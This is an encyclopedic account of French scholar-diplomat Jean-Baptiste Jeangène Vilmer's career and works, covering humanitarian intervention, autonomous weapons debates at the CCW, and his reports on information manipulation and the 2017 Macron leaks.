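# Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer: career and main works

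## Studies and first academic posts, 1996–2011

Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer (born 1978) is a French scholar and diplomat who has written on humanitarian war, drones, autonomous weapons, information manipulation and intelligence. After university posts in Canada, the United States, France and Britain, he advised the French foreign ministry and directed the defence ministry's research institute. Since 2026 he has been France's ambassador to Tanzania.

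### Training and early posts

The dates of Jeangène Vilmer's degrees come from his own CVs, the fullest of which is his *CV abrégé* (2024). He left school in 1996 with a scientific baccalauréat, specialising in mathematics, and then studied philosophy in Paris. He took a first degree (1999) and a maîtrise (2000) at Paris-I Panthéon-Sorbonne, and a DEA (2001), the diploma that then prepared students for a doctorate, at Paris-IV Sorbonne. He added a law degree from Paris-XI Orsay in 2003 and an LL.M. in international law from McGill University, in Montreal, in 2008. In 2009 he received a joint doctorate, in political science from the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS) in Paris and in philosophy from the Université de Montréal.

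He also worked for most of this time. From 2004 to 2007 he taught critical thinking and introductory ethics in Montreal's philosophy department. The summary in his *Curriculum Vitae* of March 2019 gives 2005 as the starting year, but the table in the same document gives 2004, as does *Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer* (2016), a profile on the website of FMSH, a Paris research foundation. In 2007 he went to Ashgabat as an attaché at the French embassy in Turkmenistan, where he wrote notes and monitored the news for the ambassador. His 479-page book on the country, *Turkménistan*, came out in 2010.

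He spent the last year of his doctorate, 2008–2009, at Yale's MacMillan Center. By his own account, his supervisor there was Thomas Pogge, a philosopher known for his work on global justice. In 2010 he became a postdoctoral assistant to Monique Canto-Sperber, director of the École normale supérieure in Paris, who wrote a book on the idea of just war. He lists only administrative tasks from that year, helping to create the university grouping Paris Sciences et Lettres and organising a Night of Philosophy. He then spent a year as a lecturer in the Department of War Studies at King's College London, teaching international relations theory and the causes of war. He left in 2011 for a research fellowship at McGill.

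By then he had been publishing books for six years, and the earliest have little to do with war. The author's note to a 2007 article lists *Sade moraliste* (Droz, 2005), on the Marquis de Sade as a moralist, *Éthique animale* (Presses universitaires de France, 2007), on animal ethics, and a forthcoming book on Descartes and the infinite. None of the three appears in the selected lists in his 2019 and 2024 CVs, which go back only to 2009. The note also lists two projects in progress that later became books, one on armed humanitarian intervention and one on reparations for victims before the International Criminal Court.

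### The dissertation and its vocabulary

Jeangène Vilmer's first project was his doctoral dissertation, *Au nom de l'humanité ?*, on the history, law, ethics and politics of military intervention justified on humanitarian grounds. The dissertation ran to 728 pages, according to the defence ministry's library record for *La guerre au nom de l'humanité*, the book based on it. It won three prizes, including the Aguirre-Basualdo Prize of the Chancellery of Paris, according to a 2012 press sheet from the book's publisher, PUF. The book won the Olivier Debouzy Prize in 2012 and the Académie française's Maréchal Foch Prize in 2013, according to PUF's publicity for *Éthique des relations internationales*, a textbook he co-edited.

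Its subtitle, *Tuer ou laisser mourir*, means "to kill or to let die". A state that goes to war to stop a massacre will itself kill civilians, and the book is about when that can be right. In *Préface de l'ouvrage de Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer* (2012), the former foreign minister Hubert Védrine credits Jeangène Vilmer with tracing such wars beyond the Christian West to ancient China, Greece, Rome and the Hittites. Védrine remarks that conquerors have nearly always claimed to liberate, civilise or protect. Jeangène Vilmer observes in *Pourquoi intervenir* (2012) that to act in the name of humanity, one must first know who is human and worth saving, a question Europeans answered differently in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

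Much of the book distinguishes between terms that French debate confused. For years the popular one in France was the *droit d'ingérence*, or "right of interference". Védrine complains that its promoters never managed to explain who had the right to interfere, where and for what reasons. The responsibility to protect is a different principle, which holds that states must protect their populations from mass atrocities and that other states may act through the UN when they fail. It came from the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS). MSF-Crash, a research centre of Médecins Sans Frontières, recounts that Canada's government convened the commission after NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo to seek agreement on when states may use force to protect people in another state. The commission reported in 2001, and the UN General Assembly recognised the principle in 2005. In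 *Intervenir ou pas* (2012), an interview with the French defence magazine DSI, Jeangène Vilmer describes the principle as a moral and political call to do something, with no legal obligation to intervene, and with force only as a last resort and only if the Security Council authorises it.

International humanitarian law governs conduct in any armed conflict and, despite its name, has no special connection with humanitarian interventions. Its duties include distinguishing civilians from combatants and avoiding excessive civilian harm. Whether a state may go to war is a separate question, and Jeangène Vilmer wants the two kept apart. The "sliding scale" mixes them by giving a side with a juster cause wider rights in the fighting. In DSI, Jeangène Vilmer calls this idea a legal aberration, because the same rules bind every belligerent, whatever its cause.

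All his later work draws on the distinction in moral philosophy between consequentialist arguments, which judge an act by its results, and deontological arguments, which hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. In *Pour un réalisme libéral en relations internationales*, Jeangène Vilmer (2013) puts himself on the consequentialist side, in a realist tradition that includes Raymond Aron and Hans Morgenthau. Realists hold that states pursue their own interests in a world without a common authority. He denies that this makes realists amoral, because they consider what an action will probably lead to and prefer the lesser evil to an absolute good. He calls his own version "liberal realism" because it combines realist prudence with the liberal aim of a more just world.

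### Why pure motives are the wrong test

Most realists have opposed humanitarian interventions, and most defenders of intervention have played down the self-interest of states. The book tries to combine realism with a defence of intervention, and its reasoning on motives already appears in two earlier articles. In *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness*, Jeangène Vilmer (2007) begins with the usual definition: force that one or more states use on foreign territory, without the target state's consent, to stop grave and widespread violations of the most basic rights of people who are not their own citizens. Because this defines the act by its aim, it brings in the "right intention" criterion of medieval just war doctrine, which modern writers have turned into a demand that the intervening state be disinterested. The international relations theorist Chris Brown likewise complains that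 the term "humanitarian intervention" makes the purity of the intervener's motives the defining test.

Jeangène Vilmer argues that no state can meet that demand and that none should try. States that intervene spend money and lose lives, so governments do it only when they expect some gain. A government also has a duty to protect its own citizens, and it would fail in that duty if it ignored their interests altogether.

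The usual answer is that self-interest is acceptable as long as the humanitarian motive comes first. Jeangène Vilmer replies that nobody can check which motive comes first at the moment of decision, when there is only the government's word. Historians with full access to the archives may establish it decades later. He compares the government to someone who offers to help you out of trouble, admits, once you find out, that he also stands to gain, and insists that he came mainly for your sake.

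The ICISS had proposed three ways of keeping interveners honest, and he finds fault with each:

- Collective action shows only that the participants' interests converge. The United States listed 48 states in its coalition for the Iraq war of 2003, and in his view this did nothing to restrain American self-interest.
- The consent of the victims is close to unmeasurable in a country where people risk torture for supporting a foreign army. Victims may also welcome an intervention that has quite other purposes.
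- Neighbouring countries approve or object according to their own interests, which may include seeing an ethnic group disappear, or in return for favours from the intervening power.

He replaces right intention with a test of non-contradiction. Political motives are acceptable if and only if they do not conflict with the humanitarian goal, meaning the interests of the people the intervention is supposed to save. His examples are from 1979, when Vietnam invaded Cambodia and Tanzania invaded Uganda. Both invaders acted in self-defence and ended murderous regimes. Many people now count these wars as humanitarian because of their results, and he agrees that results matter. He adds that self-defence and humanitarian results coincide partly because "killer regimes are often very bad neighbors".

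He admits that results have a drawback as a test, because no one knows them in advance. He therefore argues that before the war, a government should apply the traditional criteria of just cause, proper authority, last resort, a reasonable prospect of success and proportionality. He drops only right intention from the classic six, and concedes that just cause still includes some of it, because calling a massacre the cause of an intervention presumes that the intervention aims to end it. If the criteria other than authority are met, he has no objection in principle to a war without the Security Council's consent, or even to one by a single state. Once the war has begun, he thinks observers should judge it by its effects, its respect for international humanitarian law and the conduct of any occupation.

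It is not entirely clear how closely the book follows the articles on this point. PUF lists right intention among the book's five criteria. The book probably keeps the heading but changes the content, because in the 2013 article Jeangène Vilmer refers to the book for his general approach and then proposes replacing right intention with non-contradiction.

### Iraq, Libya and the charge of double standards

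Jeangène Vilmer's longer French article, *Éthique et politique de l'intervention humanitaire armée* (2008), applies the theory to Iraq. The legal philosopher Fernando Tesón had defended the 2003 invasion as humanitarian because it ended a tyranny. Jeangène Vilmer answers with six tests from Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, and finds that the invasion fails them. No massacre was under way or imminent in March 2003, unlike in 1988, when the regime killed 100,000 Kurds. In twelve years no one had tried to prosecute Saddam Hussein internationally, so force was not the last resort. American troops secured oil wells before they protected the population. They used cluster bombs and white phosphorus, and some of them tortured prisoners. After five years the benefits were hard to see, and the Security Council had never approved the invasion.

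The point about the oil wells is part of a test of whether the main aim was humanitarian, which he had said nobody could verify. He allows that an observer can reconstruct intentions from the way an army behaves. That is sensible, but it weakens his case against right intention, since it means there is evidence of motive once the fighting starts. His own test needs such evidence too, because nobody can tell whether a state's interests conflict with those of the victims without some idea of what the state's interests are.

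Jeangène Vilmer holds that states intervene from mixed motives, so he advises governments to admit their interests. During the 2011 intervention in Libya, Barack Obama and David Cameron spoke openly of security and migration, while Nicolas Sarkozy's government presented France as acting only to save Libyans. Jeangène Vilmer thinks the French line did harm, because a public that does not believe in disinterested states will look for a hidden motive such as oil. He also does not accept that NATO betrayed its mandate when Muammar Gaddafi fell. The Security Council had authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, and the threat to them came from the regime. He argues that regime change can be a means of humanitarian intervention but never its purpose. On this basis he calls the Kosovo war illegal but legitimate, the Iraq war neither legal nor legitimate, and the Libyan war both legal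 and legitimate.

The most serious objection to his position also arose from Libya. If massacres justified war there, the same reasoning seems to require it in Syria, and a principle that states apply only where it suits them looks like a pretext. He calls this a false problem because just cause is one criterion among several, and the likely consequences can outweigh it. He argues that intervening everywhere would kill more people than it saved, while never intervening would leave some victims to die because others cannot be saved. This is a good reply when two cases differ in their chances of success. It is much weaker when people are left without help because no capable state has an interest in them. In DSI he accepts that without such an interest even a legitimate intervention will not take place.

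Reviewers were kind to the book, but even in her favourable reading note for IRSEM (*Fiche de lecture*), the institute he would later direct, Éléonore Bouhier observes that it does not settle who should act, when, or how to start an operation. Some of this follows from judging case by case. He went further on timing in DSI. States that don't want to act like to invoke last resort, he says, yet the longer they wait, the heavier the eventual intervention and the more people it kills. For an emergency like the Rwandan genocide, with 800,000 dead in a hundred days, he would rather intervene early and in force. He also points out that fighting from a distance can endanger civilians. Over Kosovo, NATO pilots first bombed from 5,000 metres, where they were safe from air defences but could not see civilians near their targets. The altitude was lowered to 2,000 metres after the pilots asked to take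 more risk.

### Books on international justice

Before *La Guerre au nom de l'humanité*, Jeangène Vilmer published two shorter books on what happens after the fighting. *Réparer l'irréparable* ("repairing the irreparable", PUF, 2009) deals with reparations for victims before the International Criminal Court, the permanent court in The Hague that tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. *Pas de paix sans justice ?* (Presses de Sciences Po, 2011) takes up the dilemma between peace and justice that negotiators face at the end of armed conflicts. A leader who expects a trial has less reason to stop fighting, but an amnesty leaves the victims without redress.

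His other writings of the period connect both subjects to the theory of just war. He told DSI that a just war must also end in a durable peace, and listed prosecutions, truth commissions and reparations among the means of achieving it. He also saw prosecution as a possible substitute for force. In 2008 he wrote that the international indictments of Slobodan Milošević and Charles Taylor had discredited both men and helped to weaken their hold on power.

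## McGill, the foreign ministry and autonomous weapons, 2011–2016

Jeangène Vilmer returned to McGill on a Banting fellowship, a Canadian government postdoctoral award worth $140,000 over two years. According to his CV, the only source for the ranking, he placed first among 70 winners, out of 658 international applications. From 2011 to 2013 he worked in the law faculty on armed drones, targeted killing and military robots, and in the second year he taught international humanitarian law there and at the Université de Montréal. In 2013, by his own account, he turned down a tenured philosophy post in Ottawa. He joined the French foreign ministry instead.

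He then worked at the Centre d'analyse, de prévision et de stratégie (CAPS), the ministry's policy planning staff, until 2016. His portfolio, "Security and Global Affairs", covered the UN Security Council, the wars in Libya, Syria and Ukraine, the responsibility to protect, the International Criminal Court, the Horn of Africa, drones and autonomous weapons. He helped develop the government's public position on Syria and Ukraine. He kept teaching, mainly at Sciences Po in Paris. In 2015 he published a short book on the responsibility to protect and, with Franck Gouéry, a longer one on Eritrea.

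He kept writing about these subjects after he left. In *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016), he disputes what he sees as false beliefs about a war he had already called legal and legitimate. *The Responsibility Not To Veto* (2018) is a history of the idea that the permanent members of the Security Council should not use their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. A single veto can stop the Council from authorising force under the responsibility to protect. He published several pieces on drones from 2013 onwards, including one on France's turn to armed drones (2017) and a self-described "consequentialist response" to a critic (2018). In *Terminator Ethics* (2014), an essay on autonomous weapons, Jeangène Vilmer argues that death by a drone's missile is no different from death by a missile from a piloted aircraft or from a cruiser 1,500 kilometres away, and that the special outrage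 over drones is largely irrational.

### In, on and out of the loop

That essay, published in the journal *Politique étrangère* in December 2014, is mainly about lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). A slightly shorter translation, *Terminator Ethics*, appeared on the website of *Ethics & International Affairs* in 2015. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs launched in 2013, wanted states to ban such weapons before anyone had built them, but Jeangène Vilmer argues against such a ban.

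He defines a LAWS as a weapon that, once activated, finds and attacks targets without human intervention or supervision, adapting to a changing environment. Automatic weapons do not adapt in this way. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, is more advanced than a vending machine but in his view works on the same model, because a given signal always produces the same action. An autonomous weapon has some freedom of behaviour, which makes it harder to predict. He then sorts weapons by what the human does:

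| Human role | Who decides to fire | Examples | Accepted use in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A human | Homing missiles, armed drones | Lethal, in attack and defence |
| On the loop | The weapon, while a human watches and can stop it | Missile defence | Lethal, but only in defence and against objects |
| Out of the loop | The weapon, with nobody watching | Electronic jamming | Non-lethal, against objects |

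He adds that the categories blur into one another and that a single weapon may switch between them. The dispute over LAWS is about whether anyone may use the unsupervised mode to kill people.

He calls "full" autonomy a false problem. People design, program and deploy every weapon, so the word "fully" would fit only machines that other machines had designed and programmed, and nobody has an interest in a weapon outside all control. He argues that the idea is still useful to both campaigners and governments. Campaigners know that almost everyone opposes full autonomy. He points out that one group, PAX, left out the word "totally" when it cited a survey in which most Americans opposed "totally" autonomous lethal robots. Governments can define LAWS as fully autonomous, promise never to build any, and keep every weapon they want.

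Jeangène Vilmer argues that the remaining question is how much control humans must keep over partly autonomous weapons. Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which an operator who only presses "fire" each time a light comes on does not have. The operator would also need to know about the target, its surroundings and the probable effects of the strike. Jeangène Vilmer thinks states cannot avoid this debate, but he finds the term too vague to support a treaty.

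This clears up some confusion, but it also understates the problem. Human Rights Watch and the US government define autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without *further* human intervention, and a weapon can do that even though people programmed it. Armed forces may also have good reasons to give up control, and Robert Sparrow lists several in *Robots and Respect* (2016). Enemies can jam radio links or destroy satellites, submarines must stay silent to avoid detection, and air combat may depend on decisions made in seconds. Jeangène Vilmer credits Sparrow, a philosopher, with introducing the phrase "killer robots", and engages with him more directly than with any other opponent.

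### Dignity, responsibility and the laws of war

Some opponents hold that letting a machine decide to kill a person violates human dignity, however well the machine does it. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether this might be inherently wrong even if the machines saved lives overall. Jeangène Vilmer replies that those who answer yes assume what they need to prove, because they do not define dignity or explain how the machine violates it. He doubts that it matters morally whether a human or a machine kills a lawful target. He adds that the machine has no will of its own and only pursues a goal that people have set.

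He also tries to show that the position leads to absurdity. He questioned Sparrow at a conference in Toronto in March 2014, and by his account Sparrow's answer commits Sparrow to the view that the bombing of Hiroshima respected its victims' dignity more than any strike by a LAWS would, simply because the bomber had a pilot. This objection is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks killing by machine is wrong can also think the atomic bombing was wrong for other reasons, and Jeangène Vilmer himself notes that Sparrow does not justify the bombing.

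He takes objections about consequences more seriously. Critics fear that robots will enrage local people, as drone strikes did in Pakistan, and that governments will go to war more readily when they risk fewer soldiers. He answers that armies will use robots to assist soldiers on some missions rather than replace them on all. This doesn't fully address either fear, and a consequentialist has to count even irrational resentment of drones.

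He argues briefly that it will be harder, but not impossible, to establish who is to blame for an unlawful killing, because the state that deployed the weapon could be responsible, as could the designer, programmer, manufacturer or commander. Listing these candidates does not show that any of them would be guilty, however. The programmer may have worked carefully, and the commander may have had no reason to expect the mistake. Sparrow has argued elsewhere that such weapons can leave no one to blame, though he concedes that the argument is controversial and depends on a demanding idea of autonomy.

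Jeangène Vilmer thinks the most important objection to LAWS is that they could never comply with international humanitarian law, and he accepts much of this argument. He complains that engineers reduce the law to commands such as "if it's a civilian, do not fire". But a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting may be a lawful target, and a soldier too badly wounded to fight is not. Weighing civilian harm against military advantage is harder still, because it depends on a wider situation that the machine has no information about. In the French original, he finds it difficult to imagine that these weapons could ever do this unless a human in constant contact supplied the context, which would make them supervised weapons. The English version lacks this passage and is more optimistic as a result.

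Jeangène Vilmer does not demand perfection from machines, because humans break the laws of war too. He adopts what the ethicist George Lucas calls the "Arkin test", after the roboticist Ronald Arkin. An army may deploy a robot once someone has shown that it respects the laws of war at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. The law professor Marco Sassòli told the Geneva meeting of 2014 that a machine should recognise the wounded "not like God would do, but like a human being would". Jeangène Vilmer suggests that researchers could already begin by having a system identify and characterise behaviour in videos and comparing its results with those of humans. He thinks that if a machine passed the test, there would even be a duty to use it in a justified war, to spare soldiers needless risk, but he does not predict that any will pass. Machines lack the fear and hatred that lead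 soldiers to commit crimes, but also the compassion that leads some to disobey.

Sparrow objects that this is the wrong standard. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that others kill three. Soldiers can obey the law, so it is reasonable to expect them to obey it perfectly, even if they seldom do. The example is a good argument against excusing negligence, but it is less clear that a commander is negligent for choosing the weapon likely to kill the fewest civilians when every available weapon may kill some.

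His case against a preventive ban rests on the same uncertainty. States banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 because everyone could see what mines did to civilians, whereas nobody had yet seen a LAWS in operation. He thinks the precautionary principle does not settle the matter, because if such weapons turned out to spare civilians, it would be immoral not to use them. He expects that some states would ignore a ban, which would weaken the law, and that a ban might hold back useful civilian technology. In the French text he adds that compliance would be hard to verify and that a treaty would bind only the states that signed it, not the armed groups he thinks are probably the greatest threat.

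He acknowledges that states banned blinding lasers in advance, in 1995, but gives this precedent little weight. It deserves more attention because it shows that states can give up a weapon without waiting for victims. If nobody knows how autonomous weapons will turn out, that is as good a reason for the temporary halt Heyns requested in 2013 as for going ahead.

### The tank in the playground

Jeangène Vilmer proposes safeguards instead of a ban. International humanitarian law distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and anti-aircraft batteries, from those that become military through their location, purpose or use. An ambulance, for example, normally has legal protection but can lose it. Deciding when this has happened takes judgement, so he would not let LAWS attack objects in the second category. A weapon that attacks only tanks must be able to recognise a tank,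 but it does not need to tell a civilian from a soldier.

Jeangène Vilmer acknowledges that an autonomous weapon could correctly identify a tank and still kill civilians, since the tank might be standing in a school playground or a column of refugees might be passing. He answers that humans must control where they send the weapon. He considers LAWS best suited to the sea, the air and space, where there are few civilians, and would keep them out of towns. If a commander releases the weapon over empty desert, it only has to determine whether the object below is a tank. On this view, the weapon's failure in a city would justify keeping it out of cities but not prohibiting it altogether.

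Sparrow accepts much of this. He thinks robots may be able to pick out tanks, aircraft and warships reliably in a limited area, and concludes that the weapons are not inherently indiscriminate. But even when all the civilians have gone, a tank's crew may have surrendered or be too badly wounded to fight, and the law then protects them. A ship that has lost its guns can look the same on radar as one that is still dangerous. Sparrow allows that surrendering forces might carry a beacon, but this would not help people too badly hurt to signal.

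Refugees may also arrive after the launch. As two further safeguards, the weapon would stop and consult its commander when something unforeseen happened, and a human could switch off its ability to fire. Both require a working communications link, and someone has to be watching to know when to intervene, but one purpose of autonomy was to do without the link. Jeangène Vilmer concedes this in a note to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), his essay on the UN talks, where he writes that LAWS, if they ever exist, should be "on the loop" and not out of it. By his own 2014 definition, such a weapon is not a LAWS. His position ends up much closer to the campaigners' than the tone of his essays suggests, and the main remaining disagreement is whether a treaty should make human control compulsory.

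### Sparrow's case for prohibition

Because Sparrow concedes so much about tanks and ships, he needs a different reason for a ban, and he bases it on what soldiers owe their enemies. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that, even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must treat the other as a person. Killing can meet this condition if the attacker recognises the enemy as a combatant who may permissibly be attacked. When a machine selects the target, nobody seems to stand in that relation to the person killed.

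Sparrow then considers a reply much like Jeangène Vilmer's, that a robot is a tool and the officer who launches it does the killing, just as a missile officer kills people she cannot identify. He accepts that this may often be right, but argues that the means she chooses can still express contempt. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet people regard it as a war crime because it disrespects the dead person's humanity. What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and Sparrow takes the widespread revulsion at killer robots as evidence that sending one to kill is disrespectful. On this basis he calls the weapons evil in themselves and supports a treaty against them.

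Sparrow's argument is weakest in its appeal to convention, which he admits leaves the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". If people grew used to the weapons, much of his argument would no longer hold. Some of the revulsion may come from films. Jeangène Vilmer complains of a "Terminator Syndrome" that leads the public to confuse science fiction with existing drones. Sparrow also does not explain how to weigh respect for enemy soldiers against the lives of civilians if a robot did kill fewer civilians.

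Jeangène Vilmer does not press these points. In *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* he cites Sparrow's article and dismisses the whole deontological position as "nothing more than a belief without reason". That is unfair, since Sparrow gives reasons and is candid about their limits. Jeangène Vilmer also does not try, as a consequentialist could, to explain the rule about corpses by its effects, for instance on the families of the dead or the discipline of troops, and then ask whether robots have similar effects.

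### The Geneva talks

France brought the subject of autonomous weapons to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, and chaired the first informal meeting in Geneva in May 2014. Jeangène Vilmer was in the French delegation in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to the author's note to *Diplomatie des armes autonomes* (2016), the French version of an essay on the talks that he wrote in his own name.

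Delegates from 95 states attended the meeting of April 2016, up from 87 two years earlier. In the French version, Jeangène Vilmer openly says that France's priorities were a recommendation to set up a formal group of governmental experts from 2017 and a text that did not mention a possible preventive ban. France got both, but failed in its attempt to have the text describe LAWS as fully autonomous. It defined them as weapons with no link at all to the chain of command, and argued that no army would find such weapons useful. In 2014 he had described this kind of definition as a way for states to make the problem go away, citing Japan as an example, but he does not repeat the criticism when he reports the French position.

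Much of the bargaining was over single words. The German chair proposed "appropriate human involvement", partly because nobody had used the phrase before and so nobody objected to it. Several states wanted to call the CCW "an appropriate forum" instead of "the appropriate forum", which would leave them free to take the subject elsewhere. Jeangène Vilmer notes with some irritation that the ethics panel had three lawyers and a political scientist but no philosopher. He also reports that all states except China and India recognised a duty to check that new weapons are lawful before using them. That is awkward for him, because in 2014 he had named these checks as part of the first safeguard against unlawful weapons.

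The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots counted 14 states in favour of a preventive ban, among them Pakistan, Egypt, Mexico and the Holy See. Jeangène Vilmer points out that none of them could build LAWS, and that the powerful states that could opposed a moratorium. He expected more states to lose interest in a ban as the technology spread and they acquired the capacity. He therefore forecast that the expert group would not produce a moratorium. Since it had to produce something, he thought the most likely and best result was a non-binding "Geneva Document", modelled on the 2008 Montreux Document on private military companies. He had first suggested this parallel in a CAPS note of July 2014.

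His code of conduct keeps the limits on targets and places from *Terminator Ethics*. It adds that states should restrict each operation in time and area, record what the weapon does and train its operators in humanitarian law. Humans should be able to cancel an attack, and should use the weapon only when they cannot make the decision themselves, for example because communications have failed. These last two conditions conflict when communications fail, because humans then cannot cancel the attack.

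Ten years later there was still no moratorium. The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused the word "negotiate". Løvold favours a treaty, but an Associated Press report published by KSL, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, also describes two more years of talks without binding commitments. Jeangène Vilmer was right about the obstacle, but he seems to have misjudged the trend in support. During the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). This figure is not strictly comparable with the 14 of 2016, because a binding treaty could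 regulate these weapons without banning them all.

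## Director of IRSEM, 2016–2022

The Institut de recherche stratégique de l'École militaire (IRSEM), created in 2009, is the research institute of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. Its civilian and military staff do research for the ministry, publish for a wider audience and help to educate officers. According to Jeangène Vilmer's *CV* (2019), Defence Minister Jean-Yves Le Drian appointed him director by an order of 31 May 2016, and he started on 15 June.

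By his own account, Jeangène Vilmer had a staff of 45 in early 2019. His *Short CV* (2024) lists a team of 50 and an operating budget of €430,000, excluding salaries. The budget paid for postdoctoral fellowships, consultants, and about a hundred trips abroad and a hundred events a year. From 2017 he was also publication director of the institute's peer-reviewed journal, *Champs de Mars*.

He reorganised the institute during his first two years, and a document on its website lists 40 measures. In November 2018 Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, said the reform had succeeded, thanked him for giving IRSEM new life and praised its mix of academic and operational culture. He quotes her speech in his CV, but it is weak evidence of what the reform achieved, because IRSEM was part of her ministry.

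He and Alexandre Jubelin launched two projects that reached a wider public: Le Collimateur, a defence podcast, and Le Rubicon, a French-language website for strategic analysis that partners with the American site War on the Rocks. The Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian group on whose scientific board he sits, calls Le Collimateur the leading French-language podcast in its field.

His CV and the Canadian profile both give 2022 as the year he left IRSEM, though some accounts give 2021. The CV also lists the 2022 edition of La Fabrique Défense, a large public event on defence, among his duties as director. Neither document gives the month he left. He became an ambassador on 17 November 2022.

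### A replacement for "fake news"

In September 2017, four months after hackers published emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, IRSEM and CAPS, Jeangène Vilmer's former employer, set up a joint working group on their own initiative. Its report, *Information Manipulation* (2018), by Jeangène Vilmer, Escorcia and colleagues, runs to about 200 pages. They visited 20 countries, the EU, NATO and the OSCE, and conducted about 100 interviews with officials, intelligence agencies, researchers and journalists. The interviews covered how these people saw the threat and what they were doing about it, so they are better evidence of how governments responded than of the effects on voters.

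Much of the introduction is about terminology, as in his book on humanitarian war. The report rejects "fake news" because much of the harmful material is not strictly false, and because some heads of state use the phrase for any news they dislike. "Propaganda" implies promoting an alternative view of the world, whereas the recent campaigns mostly denigrate other people. "Disinformation" is the least bad of the common terms, but it includes harmless inventions, such as Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, and excludes stories that are merely exaggerated or slanted.

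The report instead uses the term "information manipulation", which has three elements: a coordinated campaign, information that is false or knowingly distorted, and a political intention to cause harm. Coordination does not require anyone to give orders. The only sign of it may be that embassies, state media, bloggers and automated accounts spread the same material.

This definition is clearer than "fake news", but it depends on intentions. The report says that the intention behind disinformation is rarely clear and that observers can only assume it. In 2007 Jeangène Vilmer had rejected right intention as a test for humanitarian wars because nobody could verify it. An intention to harm is no easier to verify, so a government that applies the definition has to guess its opponents' intentions.

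The report covers only manipulation by states that interfere in other states. It traces the problem partly to individuals, who reason badly and have lost confidence in knowledge, and partly to a loss of trust in institutions and the press. Countries are most vulnerable where they have discontented minorities, deep divisions or weak media. The report makes 50 recommendations and gives civil society the leading role and governments a supporting one. The European Council on Foreign Relations' summary, *Diplomacy dies in darkness*, lists the general recommendations, which include defining terms clearly, looking beyond the short term and making societies more resilient.

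The new term caught on quickly in Paris. The working group had been promoting it in internal notes since early 2018, and Le Drian, now foreign minister, recommended it in a speech that April. In May parliament replaced "false information" with "information manipulation" in the title of a bill.

### The 2017 leak

The attack on Macron's campaign, which had prompted the working group, later became the subject of a separate report published by IRSEM and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In *The "Macron Leaks" Operation*, Jeangène Vilmer (2019) combines press investigations, the findings of cybersecurity firms and studies of Twitter. He claims to give the most detailed single account, but not to reveal anything new. He distinguishes between the disinformation campaign, the hack and the leak, which may have been carried out by different actors.

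The disinformation campaign intensified in early February 2017, when a scandal hurt the conservative favourite, François Fillon, and Macron became the front-runner. The Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik attacked Macron, usually by quoting others. Sputnik cited a pro-Russian French member of parliament to call him a possible "US agent". Citing the local representative of Fillon's party, it also reported that French journalists in Moscow had worn T-shirts of Macron's movement, but the people photographed in them were Macron supporters. Margarita Simonyan, who ran both outlets, replied that everything they published about France had appeared first in French media. Jeangène Vilmer answers that publishing carefully chosen, unchecked quotations from partisans only looks like journalism.

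American far-right activists joined in, using the forums 4chan and Reddit and the chat service Discord to teach one another to pose as French voters. On 3 May, two hours before the last televised debate, someone posted two forged documents on 4chan suggesting that Macron had an offshore account. His opponent, Marine Le Pen, alluded to such an account during the debate.

Hackers had been sending the campaign staff deceptive emails since December 2016. Some linked to copies of Microsoft login pages at addresses such as "onedrive-en-marche.fr". One message warned about cyberattacks and appeared to come from the campaign's digital manager, but the address left out a letter of his name. The hackers got into the accounts of at least five of Macron's colleagues.

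The leak came on the evening of Friday 5 May, hours before French law required candidates to stay silent for the 44 hours until the polls closed. The 15 gigabytes of files included 21,075 emails. An American activist announced them on Twitter at 7.37 p.m., almost an hour before the links appeared on 4chan. Another American coined the hashtag #MacronLeaks at 8.49, and WikiLeaks spread it around the world at 9.31. It appeared in almost half a million tweets within a day, though many of the later ones mocked the leak. The hackers had found nothing incriminating, so they added forged messages, including one that hinted at cocaine, and old files that had nothing to do with Macron. Macron won Sunday's vote with 66.1 per cent.

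### Why it had little effect

Jeangène Vilmer attributes the failure to France's institutions, to luck, and to good preparation and reactions. France bans paid political advertising before elections and regulates airtime. French voters also relied more on established media than Americans did. An Oxford study of Twitter found that 46.7 per cent of the links shared during the French campaign led to professional news, compared with 25.9 per cent during the American one.

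He also cites "Cartesianism", a habit of critical thinking that he calls part of "the French DNA". This is the weakest part of the explanation, because he offers no evidence for it and concedes elsewhere in the report that conspiratorial media gained ground in France with the yellow vest protests, which began in 2018. If a national trait had protected voters in 2017, it should not have weakened so soon.

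The part about luck is more convincing. Until late January the polls had pointed to a run-off between Fillon and Le Pen, both of whom suited Moscow, so the attackers had little time to prepare against Macron. His career was also too short to contain many secrets. The attackers released the files too late for anyone to find a story in them. They campaigned mainly in English, and they expected rumours that Macron was gay to shock voters who did not much care.

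The report draws 15 lessons from how the campaign and the state behaved. They include learning from attacks on other countries, making every hacking attempt public, using humour, alerting the police and asking the media to act responsibly. American intelligence had helped by warning the French that Russians were penetrating some of their networks.

These are sensible precautions, but the election result doesn't show which of them worked, because the race was not close. *How to weather a hack*, the Atlantic Council's summary of the report, notes that Macron won by 32 points. A leak two days before the vote probably could not have closed that gap, even if his staff had handled it badly.

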